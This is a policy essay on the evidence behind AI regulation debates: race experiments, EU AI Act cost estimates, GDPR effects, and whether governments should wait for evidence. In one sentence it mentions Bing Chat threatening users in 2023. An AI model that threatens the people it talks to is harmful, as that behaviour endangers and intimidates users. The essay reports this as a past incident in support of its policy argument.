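Researchers can randomly assign rivals to volunteers in an experiment, though not to companies such as OpenAI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. A winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

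The predictions registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate measure of each player's taste for risk didn't predict their choices.

The headline result comes from a later, exploratory analysis. Among players who were tied in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one ($e^{0.64} \approx 1.9$). The evidence about falling behind, the effect the paper is named for, is less robust. For pairs who had both just played safe, the link between race position and unsafe play was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

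A bigger problem is that every player had a rival, so the experiment can suggest how people behave in a race but not whether the race made them less careful. Unsafe play was faster and also paid more in every round, so some players may have chosen it just for the extra money. Adding a group who play alone for the same payments, and win the prize by reaching a fixed target, would fix much of this.

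### Rushed work in structural biology

The best evidence that competition lowers quality comes from another field, structural biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who compete to be first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on objective measures such as how much detail the data resolve. The archive also shows how long each team took to deposit a structure after collecting the data.

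Hill and Stein first estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations its structure would attract, from facts known before the work began. High-potential proteins (at the 90th percentile) were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than low-potential ones (at the 10th). Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

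Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked for scientists with less reason to race. Structural-genomics groups are government-funded teams whose job is to cover a wide variety of proteins. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. Quality fell less steeply with a protein's potential in these groups than elsewhere, whereas it should have fallen just as steeply if difficulty explained the whole pattern. After subtracting the groups' pattern, Hill and Stein estimate that competition reduced working time by over four months, or about 20%, and quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

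They consider 0.4 a conservative estimate, because the government-funded groups may care a little about being first too. A survey experiment supports the same conclusion. When Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project seemed, researchers who thought it very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

The study makes it much more plausible that AI companies cut corners under pressure, and it counts as an indirect test of the claim. There are several reasons why the effect might differ in AI:

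- **Who pays for poor work.** A blurry protein structure costs its author little. An AI company may lose customers or face lawsuits, which should make the effect smaller, at least for faults that customers notice.
- **What rivals can see.** The biologists raced in secret and had to guess whether anyone was close. AI companies watch each other's launches, and can speed up or relax in response.
- **How the race ends.** The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, permanently. An AI company that launches second can take the lead again a few months later.
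- **Whether anyone can repair the damage.** Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the experiments, at an estimated cost of \$2.3 billion to \$6.6 billion since 1971. Nobody can redo a release that has already caused a catastrophe, so even a smaller effect could matter more.

### Testing time before and after rivals' launches

A direct test would examine what happens to a company's safety work when a rival launches a model unexpectedly. For each major release, researchers would collect the planned and actual number of days of safety testing, the staff hours and computing power that went into it, and any delay the company accepted because of what the tests found. They would then compare releases in which a rival launched partway through testing with releases in which none did. The results might look like this invented example:

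| Releases | Planned testing | Actual testing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival launched during testing | 30 days | 21 days | −9 |
| No rival launched | 30 days | 28 days | −2 |

A rival's launch is estimated to shorten safety testing by 7 days. Researchers should also estimate its effect on other work before a release, such as improving the model's speed. If that work shrank by the same proportion, competition made the company hurry in general, but if only safety testing shrank, the charge of neglect would be fair.

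The testing plan must date from before managers expected the rival's launch, or it may already allow for it. Comparing planned with actual testing would still miss constant competitive pressure that shortens every plan. To detect this, researchers could check whether a company plans less testing when its lead over the next-best model is small. They should also count the serious faults discovered within six months of each release, because shorter testing isn't neglect if it finds just as much.

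If the change in testing time typically varies by about 10 days between releases, detecting a 7-day effect with 80% power would take about 32 releases in each group. Five companies with four major releases a year each would take a little over three years to produce that many, but old project records could provide much of the data immediately.

The companies hold nearly all of these data in project plans, staff rosters, computing logs and the minutes of launch decisions. Outsiders see the release date and perhaps a safety report. The EU's AI Office could ask the providers it supervises for planned and actual testing times, and METR might be able to collect them at Anthropic through its employee-like access. Neither would have to publish anything about a particular model, because the comparison requires only how many days short of its plan each test fell and whether a rival had launched in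 the meantime.

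## The claim that regulation drives AI companies away or slows innovation

Opponents of AI regulation rely on empirical assumptions as much as its supporters do. They most often argue that strict rules make companies leave or withhold products, that compliance costs are more than small firms can afford, and that companies can't cope with laws that differ from state to state. Studies of privacy law give the first two claims some support. But the best-known estimate of the EU AI Act's cost is about 13 times what the underlying study implies.

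### Who relies on these claims

In the United States, these claims support proposals for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state AI laws. The Center for American Progress distinguishes preemption, which replaces state laws with federal ones, from a moratorium, which only pauses states' power to regulate AI and need not set any federal standard. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump argued that a patchwork of 50 regimes makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and told officials to draft a law overriding state AI rules. In *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards*, the AI Now Institute urges Congress to scrutinise that proposed law.

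Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI regulation. Supporters tried and failed twice in 2025, first in a budget bill and then in the annual defence bill (Transformer, *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*). In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a compromise draft that would stop states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about those risks (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

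Democrats then won both chambers in November's midterm elections and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* predicted in April that a Democratic Congress would prefer a federal framework that preserves stronger state laws, nearly the opposite of what supporters of preemption want.

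European policymakers have gone further in acting on these claims. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) promises that simpler rules on AI, cybersecurity and data will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

### How a €170,000 system became a €31 billion bill

Before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission paid for an estimate of its costs. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) based its estimate on a hypothetical average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. It listed the tasks the law would require, estimated how many minutes each would take, and priced the time at €32 an hour. This came to €10,977 a year. A security test, extra data and a fifth of an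 employee's time raised the total to €29,277, or 17.2% of the system's development cost.

To get a total for the economy, they applied this percentage to forecasts of AI investment. The calculation amounts to

$$\text{total cost} = M \times 0.172 \times h \times (1-b)$$

where $M$ is AI investment, $h$ is the share of systems that count as high-risk, and $b$ is the share of the work that companies would do without the law. For the EU in 2025, the higher of their two forecasts put $M$ at €66.3 billion, and they estimated $b$ at 36%.

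| Share of systems that are high-risk | EU cost in 2025 if companies do none of the work already | EU cost in 2025 if they already do 36% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €0.57 billion | €0.36 billion |
| 10% (the study's assumption) | €1.14 billion | €0.73 billion |
| 15% | €1.71 billion | €1.09 billion |
| 35% | €3.99 billion | €2.54 billion |
| 100% | €11.41 billion | €7.26 billion |

The much larger figure came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, a pro-industry US think tank. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller said he started from the Commission's own assessment. The study's figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion, but only if we assume that every AI system is high-risk and that no company already does any of the required work. Under the study's own assumptions, the five-year total is €2.4 billion. Mueller may have calculated his total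 differently, since his figure for 2025 alone (€10.9 billion) is slightly below the study's €11.4 billion.

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the €31 billion figure was grossly exaggerated. It pointed out that the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. Mueller had also classed about 35% of the economy as high-risk sectors, but the law covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who gets a place.

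In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller said that his cost estimate included quality management systems, and that the debate depends on what fraction of AI systems count as high-risk. He was right that the fraction matters, but even if it were 35%, the cost for 2025 would be at most €4 billion. His estimate therefore requires a much higher fraction or other large costs.

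The study's total is probably too low in some respects. Certifying the systems would double the 2025 cost to about €1.5 billion, and Renda and colleagues left out external legal advice and the cost of launching late. Most experts at their workshop thought the study's wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling it would raise the cost per system from 17% to about 31% of its development cost.

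All these figures are forecasts. Renda and colleagues assumed the law would take effect in 2022, but its duties for high-risk systems still don't apply, so no company had to meet them during the five years Mueller's estimate covers.

Some cost estimates are still cited after their assumptions have been dropped or changed. DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025), from a trade association for technology companies, lists €3.3 billion a year among the burdens on Europe, "assuming 10% of AI products are subject to it", and cites the 2021 study. In that study, €3.3 billion is the *worldwide* cost under the 10% assumption, and the EU's share is €726 million. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), by the association's director, repeats the €3.3 billion without the 10% assumption and does not explain the €31 billion in its headline.

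It also repeats Mueller's warning that compliance costs could cut AI investment by about 20%. A 17% rise in costs would have that effect only if investment fell by slightly more than 1% for each 1% increase in cost. That relationship is an untested assumption, and the 17% figure doesn't apply to most AI systems.

### What compliance costs a small firm

The claim about small firms has a stronger basis in the same study. A company with 100 employees and no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and certify its first product, plus €71,400 a year. Mueller's "up to €400,000" is roughly the sum of €330,000 and one year's €71,400. He calculated that this would take about 40% of the profits of a firm with €10 million in turnover. That implies a profit of €1 million, so the €71,400 would take about 7% in later years.

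Much of the cost is the same whatever the firm's size. Under the study's formula, a firm with ten employees would pay roughly €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year, more than six times as much per employee as a firm with 100. That would be a serious burden for a start-up with little revenue.

The evidence for these figures is thin, though. They came mainly from one expert on medical software at Philips, and six of the 11 people who gave feedback at the workshop considered them the most realistic. Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most set-up costs are fixed. They also included fees for outside auditors, whereas the final Act lets most providers of standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, assess their own systems.

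Total compliance costs are a poor measure of lost innovation. Some firms told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid making regulated systems altogether. If many did, compliance costs would fall while the damage to innovation rose. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals triggered its safety sensors. It developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at the AI Act's requirements. One story from a trade association can't show how common such cases are, but compliance estimates miss this kind of loss.

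### What happened after the GDPR

Privacy law provides the best natural experiments on how much regulation drives companies away or slows innovation. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and applied to nearly every company that handled Europeans' personal data.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Consumers lose little when an app that hardly anyone used disappears, but developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that never launched would have been popular. Janssen and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate that GDPR reduced the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

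The study's main weakness is its comparison group. The store is global and developers anywhere could have European users, so the analysis relies heavily on comparing the market before and after the law. Google also tightened its technical requirements for new apps in 2018, so some of the fall may have had other causes, though a halving is too large to dismiss easily.

Jia, Jin and Wagman made a clearer comparison in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*. An early version from 2018 found that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and that the average deal shrank by 39.6%. They had only a few months of data from after the law took effect. The comparison also double-counts any money that investors moved from the EU to the United States. If 5 of every 100 European deals moved to an American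 market of the same size, the gap would be 10 deals, although the total hadn't changed.

A third study is relevant to whether regulation favours large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

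None of these studies puts a value on privacy. An app that closed because it could no longer sell its users' locations counts as a loss of innovation, even though the law was meant in part to stop such sales. The results show that a broad, strict law can reduce entry and investment, but they don't show that people were worse off overall.

The GDPR studies are also only indirect evidence about AI. The GDPR affected small shops with mailing lists as well as Google, while the AI Act's heaviest duties cover selected uses and the most powerful models. State laws on frontier models mainly bind a few companies with large revenues, for which a few extra compliance staff are a minor expense. The GDPR evidence is therefore more useful for judging how the AI Act will affect start-ups that make hiring or medical software than for judging whether SB 53 will slow down OpenAI.

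Broader comparisons between continents are less useful. *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness* (Guinea and Sharma, 2025) argues that overregulation helps explain why Europe's digital sector is so much smaller than America's. But Europe was far behind before the GDPR, and the two economies also differ in language, venture capital and much else.

### Withheld products and the Brussels effect

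Companies have withheld or delayed products in Europe. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its multimodal models in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple launched its AI features on European iPhones about five months after their American release, citing competition law. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the privacy regulator objected. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by around half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered as people found ways around it.

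These cases concerned privacy and competition law more than the AI Act, and the products in the last two cases later returned. Threats to leave altogether have been less reliable. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might cease operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

Supporters of strict rules predict nearly the opposite. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad, either because companies follow them worldwide or because other governments copy them. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They thought both kinds of spread were likely for parts of the AI Act, especially among large US companies with high-risk systems.

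A company leaves the EU if complying with its rules costs more than the European market is worth to it. If it stays, it applies those rules worldwide only if doing so costs less than maintaining a separate European version. Software is often cheap to vary by country, so many companies may stay and follow EU rules only in Europe.

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. Their signatures show that they intend to stay in Europe, but not that they follow the code elsewhere. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one. The industry association CCIA Europe, worried about imitation, warned other lawmakers against adopting the EU's approach without careful consideration. But the delay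 to the EU's high-risk rules gives other governments less reason to copy them and companies less reason to apply them worldwide.

### California after SB 53

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, partly on the grounds that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would cover any developer doing business in California, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving their headquarters. The governor vetoed the bill, so OpenAI's prediction was never tested.

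SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no frontier developer appears to have announced that it is leaving California because of it. This counts against the view that *any* safety law drives companies out. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of SB 1047, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, while SB 1047 would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm and required them to be able to shut their models down.

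Less than a year of data on a few companies is also a small sample. If none of five developers leaves in the first year, each developer's chance of leaving in a year could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

If some AI companies had left California, a simple count of departures would not have shown why. A proposed state tax on billionaires applied to people who lived there on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. When Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX's headquarters would move to Texas, he cited a law about pupils' gender identity.

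### Whether differing state laws are unworkable

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills. Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, for example, lists his articles and testimonies on the subject, including one titled "1,000 AI Bills". But most bills never become law, and many that do have nothing to do with AI developers.

Laws can also differ without conflicting. For example, a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports also meets California's longer one. Compliance becomes difficult when one state requires what another forbids, or when dozens of small differences each need a lawyer. Nobody seems to have measured how common either problem is among state AI laws, so the claim that these laws are unworkable is still untested.

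The history of earlier technologies offers limited support for preemption. A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that differing state laws were rarely enough to justify federal override. The market also had to be truly national, with economies of scale that outweighed the benefits of local choice. Frontier models probably meet that condition, since developers sell the same model in every state. The condition is much less likely to hold for rules on how schools or the police use AI.

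Another Carnegie Endowment analysis of the failed 2025 moratorium (2025) argues that states have held back from strict AI laws mainly because they want to attract investment. This suggests that preemption is unnecessary, but the argument depends on state politicians believing that strict rules drive companies away.

### Comparing places before and after a law

Because the AI Act's high-risk duties were postponed, researchers have a year to collect a baseline for a much better test. They could compare hiring software, which the duties cover, with similar business software that they don't, such as sales software. For each new product, they would record how many days after its American launch it reached the EU and the UK. Suppose the typical EU delay rose from 20 to 80 days for hiring software but only from 20 to 40 days for sales software, while neither delay changed in the UK. The duties would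 then account for about 40 of the 60 days added for hiring software. Researchers should separately count products that never arrive, because leaving them out would hide the worst cases.

The same comparison works for investment and company location:

| Outcome | What to record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Number and size of funding rounds for start-ups in high-risk uses | Start-ups in other uses, in the EU, the UK and the US |
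| Location | Where founders register companies, and where researchers work | Similar regions without the law |
| Small firms | Their share of new products and sales | The same markets before the law |

For state laws, researchers could compare job advertisements and new start-ups in California, New York and Illinois with those in states such as Massachusetts and Washington, as long as those states have no similar law. They should start the baseline well before each law takes effect, because companies may react as soon as it passes. Share prices react fastest but are hard to interpret. Smith reports that technology shares lost \$2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, but investors were responding to everything a new Congress might do, not just its AI policy.

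Researchers should also add up the results across regions to tell whether regulation drives companies away or slows innovation overall. If the EU loses 50 start-ups and the UK gains 50, the law has moved innovation, which is bad for Europe but not for the world. If no other place gains any, the law has reduced innovation. Researchers would then need to find out which products never launched, since the law has succeeded if it blocks hiring software that failed a bias test.

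## Whether policy should wait for evidence

A government can act on an untested assumption or wait until someone has tested it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may produce useless or harmful rules, and waiting may leave people unprotected. The best-known dispute about this dilemma followed the September 2024 veto of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

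### The veto of SB 1047

The bill covered only models that cost more than \$100 million to train (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm. Developers would also have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

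In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill singled out large models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He cited no data for either of these empirical assumptions.

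Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement is weak evidence, for the same reason that the experts' support for outside audits was.

A safety law needs evidence that a danger exists and separate evidence that the law would reduce it. Newsom's request for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and Wiener's reply were both about the danger. Neither man offered evidence that safety plans or liability would make developers' models less harmful.

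After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) nine months later. By then, the report said, there was more evidence that models could help novices with biological and other weapons. OpenAI's o3, for example, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test.

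Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The delay produced useful evidence about the danger, much of it from AI companies' own reports. But it couldn't show whether SB 1047's requirements would have worked, because no company had to follow them.

### What counts as credible evidence

In July 2025, 20 scholars, including several who had worked on the California report, published a paper in *Science* on how evidence should inform AI policy. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of both, explained the argument in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). Standards of evidence differ between fields. In health policy, evidence may mean the results of randomised trials, while in economic policy it also includes forecasts.

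Almost none of the AI policy proposals examined so far would meet the health standard. The economic standard is easier to meet, but forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues accept a broad range of evidence, including simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm.

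Both groups want policymakers to focus on marginal risk. This excludes some weak arguments for regulation, such as the argument that a chatbot will repeat something anyone can find with a search engine. But it also means regulators need studies with a comparison group, and few AI studies have one.

The *Science* paper's main proposal is that law should help to produce the missing evidence, in four ways:

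- Testing before release, by outsiders as well as the developer. The published results should include how much time and access the testers had.
- Disclosure of safety practices and test results to the public, and not only to governments.
- Monitoring of harm after release, for example through a database of incidents.
- Legal protection for outside researchers. To measure misuse, they often have to get round a model's safeguards, which breaks the developer's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

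The scholars also recommend agreeing in advance on what the government will do if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about whether AI will soon help terrorists might still agree on what to do if a trial shows it does. An advance agreement would make it harder for either side to change its standard of proof after seeing the result.

Bommasani acknowledges in the interview that people have used the desire for evidence "to stymie governance". His critics make this their central argument.

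### The tobacco precedent

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof can prevent governments from ever getting that proof. Its main historical example is tobacco, which the California report covers in more detail. By 1954, an American Cancer Society study had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research, but publicly emphasised uncertainty and called for more studies.

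The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, the first federal rule required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied against anything stronger. They settled with the states in 1998 and paid an estimated \$200 billion to \$240 billion over the first 25 years.

Casper and colleagues present three anonymous quotations, about tobacco, climate change and SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations are hard to tell apart, and in all three the speaker calls for better evidence before the government acts. But this shows only that the arguments sound alike. The claim that there isn't enough evidence yet was false about smoking in 1965 and could still be true about some risk from AI, even if the person making it works for an AI company.

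The tobacco precedent is also weaker for catastrophic risks than for harms that are already happening. Tobacco companies denied a danger that had already killed many people and that researchers had measured. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies.

In all three of their main cases (tobacco, fossil fuels and the security of the early internet), governments acted too late. To estimate how often early action is worthwhile, someone would also have to collect cases in which the early warnings were wrong.

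### Why existing evidence may be biased

Casper and colleagues' stronger argument is that the available evidence comes from a process that misses some risks, so a policy based only on that evidence will miss them too. This argument doesn't depend on anyone today having motives like those of tobacco executives.

Companies decide what outsiders learn. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice may end up with little evidence to disclose.

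Many academics also have ties to the industry. Casper and colleagues criticise an earlier article, by many of the scholars who wrote the *Science* paper, for not listing the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The *Science* paper does disclose such ties. Industry ties don't refute an argument, but they are a reason to check it more carefully.

Finally, some failures produce no data until it is too late to prevent them. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% (at 95% confidence), so that record was weak evidence of safety. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety, especially as each new generation of systems differs from the one before.

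### Fifteen rules that would produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban. But for process rules, they argue, poor evidence is a reason to act, because the rules would improve it. They propose 15:

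| Aim | Rules |
|---|---|
| Build public expertise | A government institute that studies AI risks |
| Record what developers build | Registration of models, basic facts about each model, computing resources, shutdown procedures |
| Record the risks | Internal assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security measures |
| Let others check | Access to the documents, comparison of developers' documents in court, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports, labels on AI-generated content |

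In February 2025, they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United States had fully adopted only one, the government institute. Several US states have since introduced others, such as incident reports and whistleblower protections.

The claim that process rules produce evidence is itself an empirical assumption. New York's law on hiring software is a process rule, and it has produced little useful evidence. Casper and colleagues would probably reply that documents need serious outside scrutiny, which New York didn't provide. That is plausible, but it means a legislature can't count on getting evidence just by requiring paperwork.

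They also expect the rules to cost little, partly because leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. That argument is more convincing for a few large AI companies than for start-ups.

### Where the two sides differ

Despite the sharp tone of the debate, both sides support outside testing, disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Casper and colleagues complain mainly that the earlier article was vague about what regulators should do. The *Science* paper is more specific, and most of its recommendations resemble items on their list.

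They still differ on costly measures that are hard to undo, such as a ban on releasing certain models. The earlier article recommended a "high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues think a lack of evidence may be a valid reason to postpone such a policy, but not a decisive one.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rejects waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms. But it postpones work on some other risks until the relevant capabilities are closer, because safeguards are easier to design when developers know how a capability will arise. Postponing this work depends on the assumption that AI won't improve in large, sudden jumps.

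The word "committal" combines cost with permanence, but the two don't always occur together. A six-month pause in training would be expensive but temporary, while publishing a model's weights is irreversible and costs the developer very little.

### When a study is worth the delay

A simplified example shows how much permanence matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that some use of AI is dangerous and will cause \$4 billion of harm a year for ten years. A rule costing \$1 billion a year would prevent all of it. With no further information, the expected harm is \$8 billion ($0.2 \times 4 \times 10$) and the rule costs \$10 billion over the ten years, so the government shouldn't adopt it.

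Suppose a one-year study would show for certain whether the danger is real. If the government waits for the result, the expected harm in the first year is \$0.8 billion. There is a 20% chance that it will then need the rule for the other nine years, which adds an expected cost of \$1.8 billion. The total is \$2.6 billion, compared with \$8 billion without the study, so the study is worth up to \$5.4 billion.

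The government could also adopt the rule now and repeal it if the study finds no danger. That would cost \$1 billion in the first year plus the same \$1.8 billion later, for a total of \$2.8 billion. Waiting is slightly cheaper, but the answer can change if either the harm or the rule is permanent:

| Situation | Expected cost of waiting for the study | Expected cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
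| Both can be reversed | \$2.6 billion | \$2.8 billion |
| One year without the rule locks in all ten years of harm | \$8 billion | \$2.8 billion |
| The government can't repeal the rule | \$2.6 billion | \$10 billion |
| Both are permanent | \$8 billion | \$10 billion |

The second row resembles the release of a dangerous open-weight model. The third might apply if a rule permanently drove companies abroad. People who agree on the probability of danger may therefore still disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about which row applies.

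When both can be reversed, only the period of the study matters. The government should act during the study if

$$p\,q\,h > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the danger is real, $q$ the probability that the rule works, $h$ the annual harm and $c$ the annual cost of the rule. The table assumes that $q$ is 1, in which case acting during the study is worthwhile if $p$ is above 25%. If $q$ were only 53%, as for the six-claim proposal in the first section, the probability of danger would have to be above 47%.

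Real studies, such as the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, are also less reliable than the hypothetical government study. If that study had only a 36% chance of detecting a real danger, and never raised a false alarm, its value would fall from \$5.4 billion to about \$1.9 billion. A slow study may be worth even less, because its result may describe models that nobody uses any more.

For catastrophes, the argument depends almost entirely on $p$, the probability of harm. If the harm were a thousand times greater and the rule certain to work, a probability above 0.025% would justify acting during the study. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in 2024 that estimates of such probabilities aren't meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. They have a point, since nobody can distinguish 0.01% from 0.1% from the evidence on AI. But a government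 that waits is still acting as if $p\,q\,h$ is less than $c$, even if it never estimates $p$.

However bad a catastrophe would be, a rule meant to prevent it is worthless if it has no chance of working, so its proponents still need to show that it would work. Researchers can often study this even when they can't study how likely the catastrophe is, for instance by testing whether auditors find faults that someone has planted.

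### Measures that don't depend on the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor have since founded a research organisation, STABL, with Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort views of AI by whether they take its transformative potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. They think too few people do both. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but society to change at the slower speed of people and organisations.

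If institutions adopt AI slowly, governments may have more time to study some of its effects than the pace of new models suggests. A hospital, for example, has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before a new model changes how it treats patients. This is less reassuring about misuse, because criminals don't need regulatory approval to use a new model. The case for waiting for evidence is therefore probably stronger for AI in medicine than for AI that can hack.

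They also call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Some resilience measures are worth their cost even if the danger never appears. A hospital doesn't need to know how likely an AI attack is if better computer security prevents enough ordinary crime to pay for itself. The case for other measures, such as stockpiles for an unusually severe pandemic, still depends on a forecast.

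STABL plans to measure specific benefits and harms, and to test repeatedly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

### Building tests into the law

Legislators can reduce the conflict between acting and waiting by writing laws that require their own evaluation. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) examines how US public law already requires agencies to evaluate what they do. It focuses mainly on AI tools that organisations use, but the methods it compares could also test AI regulations. Among these, pilots and randomised trials can show cause and effect because they have a control group, while benchmarks, adversarial tests, impact assessments and audits can't do so alone.

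One example is a randomised trial in Colorado of an AI tool that helped staff gather facts about benefits claims. The researchers expected the tool to save time, but it didn't. Staff liked it, and it may have made their decisions more consistent. An agency that relied on user satisfaction would probably have reported a success.

Four devices could bring this kind of evidence into AI law. They work best in combination:

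| Device | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Makes a rule easier to reverse | Produces no data by itself |
| Pilot | Reveals practical problems cheaply | Volunteers may be unusually careful companies |
| Staggered introduction | Provides a temporary comparison group | Companies due to start later may change early |
| Random assignment | Makes the groups comparable | Needs many companies or decisions |

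Suppose a state wants annual software audits at 400 companies. It could choose 200 at random to start this year and have the others start next year. Before the second group starts, inspectors would check all 400 systems for serious faults, without knowing which had been audited. If 20% of the unaudited systems had such faults, 200 companies in each group would be about enough to detect a fall to 10% with 80% power. The second group would lose at most a year of protection, and many laws take effect in stages anyway.

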